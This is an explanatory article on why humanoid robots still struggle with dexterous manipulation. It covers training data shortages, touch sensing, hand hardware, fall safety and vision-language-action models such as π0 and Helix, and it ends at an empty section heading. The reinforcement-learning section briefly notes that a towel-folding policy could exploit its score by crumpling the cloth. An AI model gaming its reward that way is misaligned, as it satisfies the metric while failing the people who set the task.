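# General-purpose humanoid robots and the data problem in dexterous manipulation

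## Why robots that can walk still struggle to use their hands

Engineers design humanoid robots for places built for people, giving them a torso, two arms, two hands, and legs or sometimes a wheeled base. Waseda University built WABOT-1 in the early 1970s, Honda unveiled ASIMO in 2000, and Boston Dynamics introduced Atlas in 2013. The commercial case for the shape is that homes, factories and tools already fit the human body, so a robot with the same shape could take over a job without anyone rearranging the workplace. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Rodney Brooks points out that this case holds only if the robot can also use its hands about as well as a person. Brooks, who has built humanoids since 1992 and now sells wheeled warehouse robots, thinks that level of dexterity is decades away.

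### How a robot learns to fold a towel

Dexterous manipulation means handling objects with controlled contact, force and finger or gripper movement. Folding a towel from a laundry basket is a simple example. The robot has to find a corner in a heap that is shaped differently each time and pinch one layer of cloth without catching the layer below. It then has to lift the towel until it hangs free, lay it flat, bring the edges together and let go without pulling the fold apart.

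Most industrial robots don't face this problem. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey of robot tasks for the research group Epoch AI, describes an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. An engineer writes the path once, and the arm can repeat it because the production line delivers each frame to the same spot. A scripted path would fail with a basket of laundry, because the gripper would reach for where a corner of cloth was yesterday and miss it.

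A robot that adapts needs a policy, the learned function that turns what the robot senses into its next movements. The policy takes in camera images and joint angles and outputs a command such as "lower the left gripper two centimetres and close it". When the towel shifts, the policy uses new images to compute the next command. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a closed loop and adds that success depends on the physical effects, so a sequence of commands that looks sensible can still fail if the towel ends up on the floor.

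Engineers train policies mainly by imitation or by trial and error. Imitation starts from demonstrations, which are recordings of the sensor readings and movements as someone does the task. For the towel, a person usually steers the robot remotely (teleoperation) while a computer stores the video and the position of every motor. Imitation learning then trains the policy to reproduce the recorded actions. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the training program takes an observation *o* and the action *a* that the person chose, compares *a* with the policy's output π(*o*), and adjusts the policy to shrink the difference, averaged over all the recordings. A policy with a small average difference can still fail to fold the towel. It may match the person closely through the long reach towards the basket but miss the pinch, and the cloth may then lie in a position that no demonstration covered.

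Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error, scoring each attempt. The aim is to maximise the expected value of *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + …, where *r*ₜ is the score at step *t* and γ, usually a little below 1, makes later scores count for less. *LeRobot* (2026), a paper on an open-source robotics library, also uses this standard notation. Somebody has to define the score, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, warns that a learner can exploit it in undesirable ways. For example, a towel-folding policy that earned points for making the cloth cover less of the table could crumple it into a ball.

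Trial and error also needs some early success to build on. Understanding AI's *robot startups are trying everything* describes a 2017 experiment in which researchers tried to teach a simulated robot to hammer a nail. The robot never learned when it was scored only on completing the task. When it also earned points for partial progress, it learned in 50 hours of training, but its technique was awkward. With 25 human demonstrations, it learned a better technique in about six hours. Many developers therefore combine trial and error with demonstrations, which is partly why demonstrations are in demand.

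### Why legs came first

In April 2026 a humanoid named Flash ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes and 26 seconds, navigating on its own and beating the human record of 57:20. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that only six teams had finished the previous year's race, each taking more than two and a half hours with operators guiding the robots throughout. In August another humanoid ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, then hit the padded barrier at the finish and fell over. In ABC News' *A Chinese humanoid robot sets a new 100-meter sprint record* (2026), Dennis Hong, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, called the run a significant milestone but thought the fall pointed to harder problems, such as noticing an unexpected obstacle or recovering from a mistake and continuing to work.

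Running on a known course tolerates small errors. Rivière and Denain note that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when grasping a glass. In the room, the robot hits nothing and can correct the error with its next step. At the glass, its fingers close beside the glass or knock it off the table, and no later correction can undo that. Ken Goldberg (2025), in *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics*, an essay connected with an editorial in the journal *Science Robotics*, notes that even an error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. Folding cloth requires less precision. The roboticist Benjie Holson, whom Brooks quotes, guessed from videos that robots trained on demonstrations work to within 1–3 cm, and judged that just fine for folding towels and T-shirts. This may be one reason why folding appears in so many demonstrations.

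Robots can also practise walking quickly in simulation. The humanoid company Figure had a virtual copy of its robot try to walk millions of times in a physics simulator, then installed the resulting policy on the physical robot, which walked. Figure said this produced years of simulated experience in a few hours, and Understanding AI reports that almost every humanoid maker now teaches walking this way. Simulation helps less with teaching robots to use their hands, because simulators poorly reproduce friction and how soft objects bend.

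In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that giving them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old was difficult or impossible. The usual explanation of Moravec's paradox is that seeing and moving feel effortless because evolution refined them over millions of years, whereas abstract reasoning is recent and takes noticeable effort. Yet Moravec counted mobility among the hard problems, and robots can now outrun people. The paradox therefore describes what is hard to engineer at a given time, which can change once someone finds an easy way for robots to practise a skill.

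Karol Hausman of Physical Intelligence, a company that builds models for robots, says in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robots could clean an entire house more than a decade ago if a person teleoperated them. If the same arms can do the work under human control, they lack a good policy rather than better hardware. Brooks puts more weight on touch, which a camera cannot supply. He describes films from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds, then needs four times as long with her fingertips anaesthetised.

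Some of the evidence against Brooks on this point comes from Holson, who works with him. Holson drew up fifteen household challenges for humanoids, choosing tasks he expected to require more than cameras and simple grippers. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, he admits that he "wildly underestimated" robots with only that equipment. Physical Intelligence's robots had inserted a key and spread peanut butter without any force sensing, apparently needing only more video demonstrations.

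### The 100,000-year data gap

Language models had a head start because people had already filled the internet with text for other purposes, and text is both what these models take in and what they produce. A robot needs data that pairs sensor readings with the movements that followed. An ordinary video of someone folding a towel shows the cloth and the hands, but not the motor commands or the forces at the fingertips. Brooks traces the shortage of touch data to older inventions. People invented telephones, cameras and writing to carry speech, images and language to other places or times, but never invented anything comparable for touch. The largest openly available dataset of robots performing tasks, ABC-130K, holds 3,500 hours of demonstrations, according to Understanding AI.

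To quantify the contrast, Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read or view the text and images used to train a modern vision-language model. He relies on a social media post by Kevin Black of Physical Intelligence to convert tokens, the small pieces of text or image that a model processes, into years. Someone who reads 250 words a minute, day and night, gets through about 130 million words a year, or 13 trillion in 100,000 years. That is near the low end of the range that the Dwarkesh Podcast gives for frontier models, tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. The estimate is rough, though, since Goldberg gets the same 100,000 years from text alone in an interview in The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025).

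For robots, a "year" means a year of recorded operation. The largest teleoperated dataset Goldberg knew of contained about one year of data, so the gap is 100,000 to one. He remarks that at current collection rates, a general-purpose robot would arrive in 100,000 years.

This analogy is imperfect in several ways. Reading time and robot time hold different amounts of information. The investment firm Wing VC notes in *The Data Pyramid in Robotics* that a second of video of a gripper creeping towards a cup contains much less information than 30 tokens of text, which would make the real gap wider. Nobody knows whether a robot needs as much data as a chatbot, though Goldberg expects it to need more. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast, a person can learn to teleoperate an unfamiliar robot within hours, which suggests that a better learner could manage with far less data, although that person has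 spent a lifetime handling objects.

The largest weakness is that robot-years are not calendar years. It Can Think's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a robotics newsletter, does a rival calculation. It sets a target of 2 trillion useful tokens, about what the language model Llama 2 had, and assumes that a robot yields ten a second. One robot would need more than 6,300 years of continuous work. The newsletter multiplies by ten because much of that time would be useless, and rounds up to 70,000 years. Then it divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulated data and by ten again for video of people:

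70,000 ÷ 1,000 ÷ 10 ÷ 10 = 0.7 years

The divisors are guesses, by the newsletter's own account, and they assume that the different kinds of data can simply be added together. But the exercise shows how much the estimated gap depends on the assumptions. Sergey Levine of Physical Intelligence, quoted by Wing VC, used another yardstick, the datasets for models that handle both images and text, and put the gap at a factor of 10 to 100, compared with Goldberg's 100,000.

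Goldberg's "one year" is also out of date. A year of round-the-clock recording is about 8,800 hours, and IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that the data company Scale AI collected more than 100,000 hours of real-world robotics data in one year, over eleven times as much. The number shows how short of data robotics was in 2025, but it can't be used to predict a date. Goldberg's practical advice doesn't depend on it. He wants companies to combine learning with conventional engineering until robots are good enough for paid work, and then let the working robots collect the data. He co-founded Ambi Robotics, which follows this plan with the package-sorting robots it sells.

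### Three questions that often get mixed up

Arguments about the data gap tend to run three questions together:

1. Is there enough data?
2. Does more data give generalisation, meaning success with objects, places or tasks that were absent from training?
3. Does generalisation give reliable work?

A large robot dataset can improve one skill without producing a general-purpose robot. Ambi's machines gathered 22 years of robot data in four years, by Goldberg's count, while sorting over 100 million packages. The data made the sorters better and helped with the related task of stacking packages, but it did not produce a robot that folds towels. Goldberg says general-purpose robots need variety in tasks, objects and environments, and sorting packages supplies little of it.

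Roboticists disagree mainly about whether varied data at scale would be enough. At a May 2025 debate in Atlanta, summarised in MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, Russ Tedrake described a two-armed robot that learned to core and slice apples of differing size and firmness. As the demonstrations grew across several tasks, the robot began to recover from its own errors, a behaviour that engineers had previously programmed by hand. Tedrake sees this as the same effect that scale has had in language and vision. Aude Billard answered that real-world data is scarce and physical tasks vary endlessly, so scaling without underlying structure risks brittle systems. Leslie Kaelbling worried about robots that work "until they suddenly don't". The apple result gives Tedrake some support, but it does not show that a robot could do an unfamiliar job in an unfamiliar kitchen. An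 August 2026 survey, *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models*, still treats the question as open.

Reliability is separate from generalisation. The welding arm is extremely reliable but doesn't generalise at all. A policy that folded 95 out of 100 towels it had never seen would generalise well, but in a laundry that handles 1,000 towels a day it would leave 50 for a person to sort out. An impressive feat can easily hide poor reliability. The robots that surprised Holson in his challenges succeeded only about 52% of the time on average, according to Rivière and Denain.

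Total hours of recordings are weak evidence that data supply is becoming less of a bottleneck. Better signs would be recordings that cover more homes, objects and tasks, and robots that pay for themselves while adding to the data. In Understanding AI, Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, calls the second a chicken-and-egg problem, since robots need data before they can do useful work and useful work is what would generate the data.

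The cleanest test of generalisation is to train the same model on larger and larger shares of the data and try each version on towels and rooms that were not in any of the training data. Steady improvement would be good evidence, particularly if the developers stated whether the object, the room or the task was new. Holson describes operators repeating a task hundreds of times to teach it, and a robot that generalised well should need far fewer repetitions for each additional skill. It also helps if outsiders run the tests. It Can Think's *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* describes RoboArena, a community-run service that compares policies in a tournament, partly because individual robot trials are so expensive and partly because outside tasks make it harder to tune a policy to the test.

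Showing that a robot works reliably takes days of unedited operation at a customer's site, with a count of every time a person intervened, including remotely. Gao and colleagues propose judging such systems on robustness, efficiency, safety and autonomy, and they caution that these measures interact. A company can reduce the number of interventions by withholding help that the robot needed, but the robot then fails at the task.

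## Hands, motors, touch sensors and batteries

A policy can only move the joints a robot has and react to what its sensors measure. If neither the cameras nor the fingertips detect that a glass is slipping, training can't make the robot tighten its grip in time.

### From two fingers to five

A degree of freedom is one independent way in which a mechanism can move. The middle joint of a finger has one because it only bends, while the knuckle at the base has two because it also swings sideways. A simple gripper, whose two jaws slide together and apart, has one in total. For its humanoid, the Chinese company LimX Dynamics lists a two-finger gripper with one degree of freedom, a three-finger gripper with four and a five-finger hand with six. With only six, most of the hand's joints can't move independently. The hand of NEO, a home robot made by 1X, has 22 in the fingers and palm and three more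 at the wrist. Counts for the human hand usually fall in the twenties, depending on how one treats the palm and wrist.

A robot hand's joint count can be misleading. In Humanoid.guide's *1X details Neo robot hands ahead of consumer humanoid launch*, Dar Sleeper, 1X's head of product and design, complains that makers include joints that have no motor, or that have a motor to close them but only a spring to open them. Sleeper is promoting a hand that powers every joint in both directions, but the distinction matters because a finger that relies on a spring to open can't push outwards with a chosen force, as a person does to hold a bag open from the inside.

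Factories still mostly use simpler tools. Brooks notes that engineers developed the two-jaw gripper in the mid-1960s and that one German company, Schunk, now sells over 1,000 varieties. Suction cups are the other common choice. Brooks thinks nobody has made jointed fingers strong, robust and long-lived enough for real industrial work. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026), by contrast, argues that a gripper limits a robot to picking, placing and pushing. This understates what grippers can do, since robots with only grippers have folded laundry and turned keys. But a gripper struggles to turn a screwdriver between its fingers, so the robot has to rotate its whole wrist.

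### Driving a finger

A small electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque. Gears with a ratio of *N* give the joint about *N* times the motor's torque, less friction, but turn it at 1/*N* of the motor's speed. A motor small enough to fit in a finger needs a high ratio to grip hard, and 1X says that 100:1 and 200:1 are common.

High gear ratios make a finger stiff and insensitive to light contact. Friction in the gears absorbs small contact forces before they reach the motor, so the motor can't be used to sense them. The motor's inertia, as felt from outside, also grows with the square of the gear ratio, so the same motor resists a sudden knock 100 times as much at 100:1 as at 10:1, and the gear teeth take the shock. 1X uses ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1, which are low enough for a push on the fingertip to turn the motor backwards. The robot can then measure the push,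 and the finger can give way when a drawer closes on it.

Low gear ratios need bigger motors, which don't fit in the fingers. 1X puts the motors in the forearm, which is also the source of much of a person's grip strength, and runs tendons through the wrist to pull the fingers. Tesla did the same with an earlier hand for its humanoid, Optimus, and Electrek reported that the forearm became heavier as a result. The rest of the arm has to carry that weight, and the tendons have to withstand rubbing and bending at the wrist.

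There is also a trade-off between force and durability. Honda says a fingertip on its robot hand can press with 50 newtons, about the weight of a 5 kg object, for up to 150 seconds. The time limit is probably due to heat building up in the motor. The hand has completed 450,000 test cycles, including 24,000 that involved lifting 5 kg. A robot that grasped something every ten seconds would make 2,880 grasps in an eight-hour shift, so it would reach 24,000 in just over eight shifts and 450,000 in about 156. 1X reports millions of cycles for its finger assemblies and over two million for its wrist joints under high loads. Neither company says when the parts failed, so these figures are minimum lifetimes under test conditions. Hands may wear out sooner in real work, which exposes them to grit, odd angles and accidents.

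### Tesla's trouble with hands

Tesla's difficulties are unusually well documented because its chief executive, Elon Musk, discusses them with investors. He called the hand and forearm "incredibly difficult" on an earnings call that Teslarati covered. The Next Web's *Musk says Optimus will be the hardest product Tesla has ever scaled* reports that by the second quarter of 2026 he was telling investors that no robotics company had replicated the human hand.

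On the next quarterly call, in October, an Optimus engineer said the hand was one of the hardest hardware problems and that the custom gears still raised reliability concerns. According to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026), Musk said that fingers must be soft enough for delicate objects yet withstand constant wear, and that a robot can't heal the way skin does. One of his goals was a robot that doesn't wear out after a month. He now expects the first deliveries to outside customers around the end of 2027.

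The account of what goes wrong in the factory is less certain, because it comes from unnamed sources who spoke to the news site The Information and has been relayed by other outlets. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) lists fragile hands, misaligned parts and suppliers who can't maintain quality at volume. Workers reportedly still fit more than 100 screws and small components in each hand, though *Elon Musk Wants To Build 20,000 Optimus Robots A Week* (Tiarsmith, 2026) notes that Tesla has not confirmed this. *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot* (Tangermann, 2026) adds that Tesla is developing a replaceable "sensing glove" instead of building touch sensors into the hand. That would fit Musk's worry about wear, since a technician could change a worn glove without rebuilding the fingers. Better hands alone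 wouldn't be enough, however, because according to the same report the robots take days to learn basic tasks, despite hundreds of thousands of hours of training data.

### How a robot measures touch

A six-axis force sensor in a fingertip measures force in three directions and twist about three axes. It gives the total load but can't separate simultaneous contacts. A skin of many small pressure sensors shows where the contacts are. Honda combines the two, with 288 channels of touch sensing across the fingers and palm. 1X's skin also measures shear, the sideways drag on the surface, which helps the robot detect that an object has begun to slip.

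In camera-based skins, a tiny camera inside the fingertip films the back of a soft, lit pad, and software works out the contact from how the pad deforms. GelSight, developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), is the best-known design. These skins capture fine detail, but the camera takes up room in the finger and the pad wears down.

Figure puts a camera in the palm of its latest humanoid, Figure 03. The camera shows the object when the hand blocks the view from the head, for example inside a cupboard, but it doesn't measure force. A sensor in each fingertip does, and it can detect forces as small as three grams, about the weight of a paperclip. Figure designed its own sensors because it found that those on the market couldn't withstand real-world use.

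Brooks reports that a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors in its hairless skin, with around 1,000 at the tip of each finger. Some respond to the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip, others to steady pressure or to stretching skin. Honda's 288 sensor channels are about one-sixtieth of the hand's total, although a channel is not equivalent to a receptor.

Vision misses much of this information. A camera can show a sponge flattening, but a steel bolt looks the same whether the fingers hold it loosely or tightly. Transparent objects are hard to see, and the fingers often hide the point of contact. Brooks gives the example of reaching into the inner pocket of a bag, recognising several objects by feel and pulling out the right one.

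### Does dexterity need touch data?

Brooks's case against learning dexterity from video starts with three successes of machine learning: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. In each case, engineers first built a stage that prepares the data in a way suited to human perception or language, although all three seem to learn from raw data. Speech systems split sound into frequency bands, drawing on work by telephone engineers on which parts of a voice a listener needs. Image networks look for the same pattern everywhere in a picture, a structure inspired by studies of vision in cats and monkeys. Language models receive text already cut into tokens.

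Brooks argues that nobody has built an equivalent first stage for touch. He also doubts that humanoid companies are teaching robots the right thing, since people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it, rather than reacting afresh to each sensor reading. He concludes that the first profitable use of humanoids with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away.

Brooks's argument is weakest where it moves from people to robots. The woman who fumbled the match with numb fingertips had learned that skill with touch. A robot that never had touch might learn to rely on other cues, as one reader suggested in the comments on his essay. Another reader mentioned Kim Stenger, who was born without a sense of touch and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from what factory work or nursing requires. He also said that he objects to using ordinary cameras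 alone, not to using other sensors. Language models are still an awkward precedent for him, because by his own account everyone had expected that a machine would need experience of the physical world to produce fluent language, and language models did it without that experience.

Robots have since done more without touch than Brooks's argument suggests. Physical Intelligence had successes on Holson's household challenges, and the first version of Figure's control model, Helix, ran the robot's upper body using only images and joint positions. But robots still often failed the challenges, and touch might have prevented some of those failures.

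Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes the company's first policies that depend on palm cameras and fingertip touch sensors. Its videos show a robot unscrewing a bottle cap, taking a single pill from an organiser, pushing exactly 5 ml from a syringe and picking small metal parts out of a pile. Figure says that such tasks were previously out of reach, but it gives no success rates. It also does not report results with the touch sensors switched off, which would show how much they contributed.

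Brooks had singled out Figure and Tesla for relying on vision, and both are now working on touch sensors. This supports his argument about hardware but also suggests a way around the lack of touch data. A hand that senses force can record touch whenever it is used, so the data needn't come from people's hands. Brooks praises an MIT device that records touch data during demonstrations. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 cm away, and the robot's fingers copy the person's while sensors in the robot's fingers record each contact.

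Brooks's claim therefore looks too strong for tasks in which mistakes are visible on camera, such as folding a towel. It is more convincing for work done out of the camera's view, or where too much force breaks something before the damage is visible. A direct test would be to train the same policy with and without touch readings and compare the two versions on the same tasks.

### What the makers publish

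Specifications for whole robots are incomplete. In the table below, Figure 03's payload comes from the technology site nextpit and its battery figures from Notebookcheck. NEO's payload and battery figures come from the repair site iFixit, and its price from 1X. The Decoder's *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors* describes the earlier Optimus hand. The Atlas entries come from Boston Dynamics (2026) and its product page, and the H2 Plus entries from its Chinese maker, Unitree. A dash marks a missing figure.

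| Robot | Hand | Payload | Battery | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | Five fingers, fingertip sensors, palm camera | 20 kg | 2.3 kWh, 5 hours | – |
| 1X NEO | 22 degrees of freedom plus 3 at the wrist, touch-sensing skin | 8 kg per arm | 0.84 kWh, 4 hours | $20,000, or $499 a month |
| Tesla Optimus | 22 degrees of freedom plus 3 in the forearm (earlier version) | – | – | – |
| Boston Dynamics Atlas | Touch sensors in fingers and palm | 30 kg sustained, 50 kg briefly | 4 hours, or 2 with heavy lifting | – |
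| Unitree H2 Plus | Five fingers, 22 degrees of freedom, touch sensors | 7 kg arm payload, 15 kg peak | 0.97 kWh, about 3 hours | – |

Payload mostly reflects the strength of the arms, back and legs, so a robot that lifts 30 kg may still be unable to button a shirt. Prices are hard to compare because hands often cost extra. RobotShop's *Unitree H2 Overview* gives a starting price of $30,000 for the basic H2, which comes without dexterous hands. MIT lists a quote of $60,000 for the research version of Unitree's much smaller G1 with three-fingered hands.

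Dividing battery capacity by running time gives an average power of about 460 watts for Figure 03, 320 for the H2 Plus and 210 for NEO. The makers don't say what the robots were doing during that time, and heavy lifting can halve the running time, according to Atlas's figures. For a robot meant to work around the clock, charging time matters as much as running time. Figure 03 stands on a pad that charges it through its feet at 2 kW, so a full charge takes at least 70 minutes after every five hours of work. Atlas swaps its own battery in three minutes, and the used one charges in an hour and a half.

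### Falls

The emergency stop on a welding arm cuts the power, and brakes hold the joints. A humanoid on two legs stays up only because its motors keep correcting its balance, so an emergency stop that simply cut the power would make it collapse onto whatever is beside it. The H2 Plus has a remote emergency stop, and MIT's G1 came with a gantry to hang it from.

A robot's attempt to stay upright can endanger people nearby. Brooks explains that when a robot starts to tip, its motors put a lot of energy into the legs. The legs lose that energy by pushing against the ground if the robot recovers, but if it falls, they swing freely and can hit a bystander hard.

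Falls are more dangerous with larger robots. Brooks points out that doubling every length of a robot multiplies its mass by eight. Its centre of mass is also twice as high, so a fall releases 16 times as much energy. Assuming the centre of mass is halfway up, a falling 90 kg Atlas would release roughly 840 joules and a 30 kg NEO about 250. NEO's soft body and the foam on Figure 03 can soften a blow but don't prevent a fall. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres from a full-size robot while it walks.

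Safety standards were written mainly for machines that remain stable when they stop. Under the general rules for machinery, an emergency stop must either cut the power immediately or bring the machine to a controlled halt and then cut the power. A humanoid needs the second kind so that it can squat or sit down first, and its motors, sensors and computer must keep working while it does. In 2025 the International Organization for Standardization was drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively.

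Until such rules are settled, the accepted solution is a workcell, an area that physically separates the robot from people. This removes part of a humanoid's commercial appeal, because someone has to rearrange the workplace around it. A commenter on Brooks's essay, apparently from Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid Digit, gave 24 months as a conservative estimate for when a robot could safely leave the workcell in industrial settings. Brooks told him not to expect it that soon, since approval is hard to get even for wheeled robots, which don't fall over when the power fails.

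## How a model turns images and instructions into movement

A robot folding a towel needs new targets for its motors many times a second. Many developers now compute those targets with a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Physical Intelligence's π0 is one of the best-documented VLAs. *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) explains how the model works and how long each stage takes.

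### One control cycle

1. The robot takes two or three pictures, typically one of the whole scene and one from each wrist. An image encoder turns them into tokens in the same format as the words of the instruction. This takes 14 milliseconds.
2. A vision-language model, which is a network trained to relate images to text, processes the pictures and words together. π0 uses PaliGemma, an open model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). This takes 32 milliseconds.
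3. A smaller network with 300 million parameters, the "action expert", combines the result with the current joint angles and generates the next 50 movement targets. It needs ten passes, which take 27 milliseconds in total.
4. The motors drive the joints to one target after another, at up to 50 a second.

The computation takes 73 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card. Each target is a list of 18 numbers, enough for two six-jointed arms, two grippers, a moving base and a torso that goes up and down. Lists for simpler robots have zeros in the unused places, so one network can learn from seven kinds of robot.

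Some policies output hand positions instead of joint angles. The policy in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) outputs a target position and orientation for each gripper. A conventional program then calculates the joint movements needed to reach those targets and keeps the arms from colliding.

### Why Helix runs at three speeds

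Large vision-language models can recognise many objects and interpret many instructions but are slow, while small policies are fast but much less general. Figure's *Helix* describes a model that combines the two. System 2, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, updates seven to nine times a second. System 1, which has 80 million parameters, issues movement commands 200 times a second.

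A glass that slips out of the robot's hand just after a System 2 update can fall about 8 cm before the next one, but only about a tenth of a millimetre in the 5 milliseconds between two System 1 commands. System 1 can therefore correct a grip when System 2 would respond too late, provided the sensors detect the slip quickly enough.

System 2 sends System 1 a latent vector, a list of numbers that represents what the robot should be doing. Training adjusts both networks to reduce errors in the robot's movements, so System 2 learns to produce numbers that System 1 can use, and engineers don't have to assign them meanings. When the robot is operating, System 1 combines the latest vector with newer images and joint positions. The vector is always slightly out of date, so Figure included the same delay in training.

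The first Helix controlled 35 degrees of freedom in the wrists, fingers, torso and head, but not the legs. It also output the percentage of the task completed, which made it easier to run one skill after another.

Adding the legs makes control harder, because lifting a pan shifts the robot's balance and taking a step changes what its hands can reach. In Helix 02, Figure extended System 1 to every joint and put a third network, System 0, beneath it. System 0 has only 10 million parameters and receives joint positions and body motion, but no images. It sends motor commands 1,000 times a second so that the robot follows System 1's targets without falling over. Figure trained it in simulation to copy recorded human motion, and it replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

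In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in a sequence of 61 actions over four minutes. It closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. Figure doesn't say how many attempts the demonstration took.

### Fifty movements at a time

π0 produces 50 targets a second, but each full computation takes 73 milliseconds, so computing one target at a time would yield only about 14 a second. It instead uses action chunking, predicting 50 targets at once to cover one second of movement. The robot carries out the first 25, then takes new pictures and computes another 50. Toyota's policy works at 10 targets a second, predicting 16 at a time and using eight.

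The drawback is that the robot doesn't react to new images partway through a chunk of actions. A glass knocked off a table reaches the floor in about 0.4 seconds, so it could land before π0 processes the next images. Black and colleagues tried averaging overlapping chunks, a known way to smooth the transitions between them, but found that it made the policy worse.

OpenVLA, an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, doesn't predict movements in chunks. It outputs them as a series of tokens, much as a language model outputs words, and wasn't designed for high-frequency control. When Black and colleagues trained it on their own data, it struggled with tasks such as folding a shirt and bagging groceries. π0 did far better, even in a version trained for no more steps than OpenVLA. The two models differ in other ways too, so π0's advantage can't be attributed to chunking alone.

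### From noise to a joint angle

π0 generates its movements by flow matching, a relative of the diffusion methods that produce images. Training starts with a recorded action *a* and a random number ε, the noise. The training program mixes them in a proportion τ between 0 and 1:

a_τ = τa + (1 − τ)ε

At τ = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at τ = 1 it is the recorded action. The network receives the mixture, τ and the robot's observations, and learns to predict *a* − ε, the direction and distance from the noise to the action. (The paper prints this target as ε − *a*, but its own stepping rule only reaches the action with *a* − ε.)

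Suppose the person in the demonstration moved an elbow joint to 30° and the noise is −10°. At τ = 0.25, the mixture is 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × (−10) = 0°, and the network should output 30 − (−10) = 40°. Real systems first rescale the angles to a small range, but degrees are easier to follow.

On a working robot there is no recorded action, so the program starts with random noise and uses the network to predict how far to move it and in which direction. It moves the noise a tenth of the predicted distance, runs the network again on the new value, and continues for ten steps in total. If the noise is again −10° and the network predicts 40° each time, the angle rises by 4° a step and reaches 30°. π0 does this for all 50 targets in a chunk together, so the movements fit one another.

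A more direct method is regression, the plain form of behaviour cloning, which trains a network to output the angle with the smallest average squared error. This works well when there is one right answer, but often there are several.

Suppose a gripper can grasp a mug from the left, with the wrist at −40°, or from the right, at +40°, and half of the demonstrations use each grasp. An output of +40° is correct in half the cases and wrong by 80° in the other half, so its average squared error is 3,200. An output of 0° is always wrong by 40°, so its average squared error is 1,600. A model trained by regression to minimize squared error will therefore output 0°, which sends the gripper straight into the mug.

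Flow matching can keep the two grasps separate. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 40° and the mixture at τ = 0.5 is +20°. If the recorded angle was +40°, the noise must have been 0°, the most likely value. If it was −40°, the noise must have been +80°, which is about one-seventh as likely. Averaged over both possibilities, *a* − ε is about +21°, so the network pushes the angle towards the right-hand grasp. At −20°, it pushes the other way. With a perfectly trained network, noise of +30° first falls to about +21° over the early steps and then rises to +40°. Negative noise ends at −40°. The random draw therefore determines which of the two grasps the robot makes, and the robot doesn't aim for an angle between them.

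Yet Figure trained the first Helix with a "standard regression loss" and says it picked up thousands of unfamiliar objects. Averaging may matter less when the operators who recorded the data worked in similar ways. A policy that updates 200 times a second may also stop averaging quickly, because once the hand is slightly to the left of the mug, only the grasp from the left still makes sense. Figure hasn't published a comparison of the two methods, and it doesn't say which one Helix 02 uses.

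### What images and text from the web contribute

Pretraining is the first stage of training, on large, varied data. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to a particular task using a smaller dataset. π0 and the first Helix each began with a vision-language model that someone else had pretrained on images and text from the web.

Web data mainly helps the model recognise things and follow instructions. When Figure asked a robot to pick up "the desert item", it chose a toy cactus. Figure had only about 500 hours of robot recordings and tested the robot only on objects that did not appear in them, so the model almost certainly learned the link between deserts and cacti from the web. It had to learn how to close the fingers around the cactus from the robot data.

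Black and colleagues tried to measure the benefit of starting from a vision-language model by comparing π0 with a smaller model that didn't. π0 followed instructions much more accurately. It also did better when a person broke the job into steps such as "pick up the napkin", and gained somewhat less when a second vision-language model supplied the steps. The smaller model gained nothing overall from a person's help, because it often failed to follow the steps.

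Black and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. The smaller model had 470 million parameters against π0's 3.3 billion, because a large model is hard to train on robot data alone, and it still used a pretrained image encoder. So the result supports starting from a vision-language model but doesn't isolate the effect of web data.

The Chinese business news site 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn) reports in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* (2026) that Figure's Helix 02 started from a ready-made vision-language model, while the later Helix 2.5 starts from random weights, with no earlier training. Figure pretrained Helix 2.5 only on Index, its own dataset of human behaviour. The company intends Index to do for physical behaviour what internet text did for language models.

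Starting from random weights also makes the experiment cleaner. Figure trained a second model with the same design and task data but without Index, so any difference must come from Index. The complete-task success rate in 30 unfamiliar homes was 56% with Index and 9% without. However, neither model started from a vision-language model, so the experiment can't show whether leaving one out helped or hurt. The tests were tidying a living room, making a bed and folding towels, all tasks Figure had trained the robots on elsewhere. They covered much less of what web data provides than a request for "the desert item" would.

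### Toyota's blind comparison

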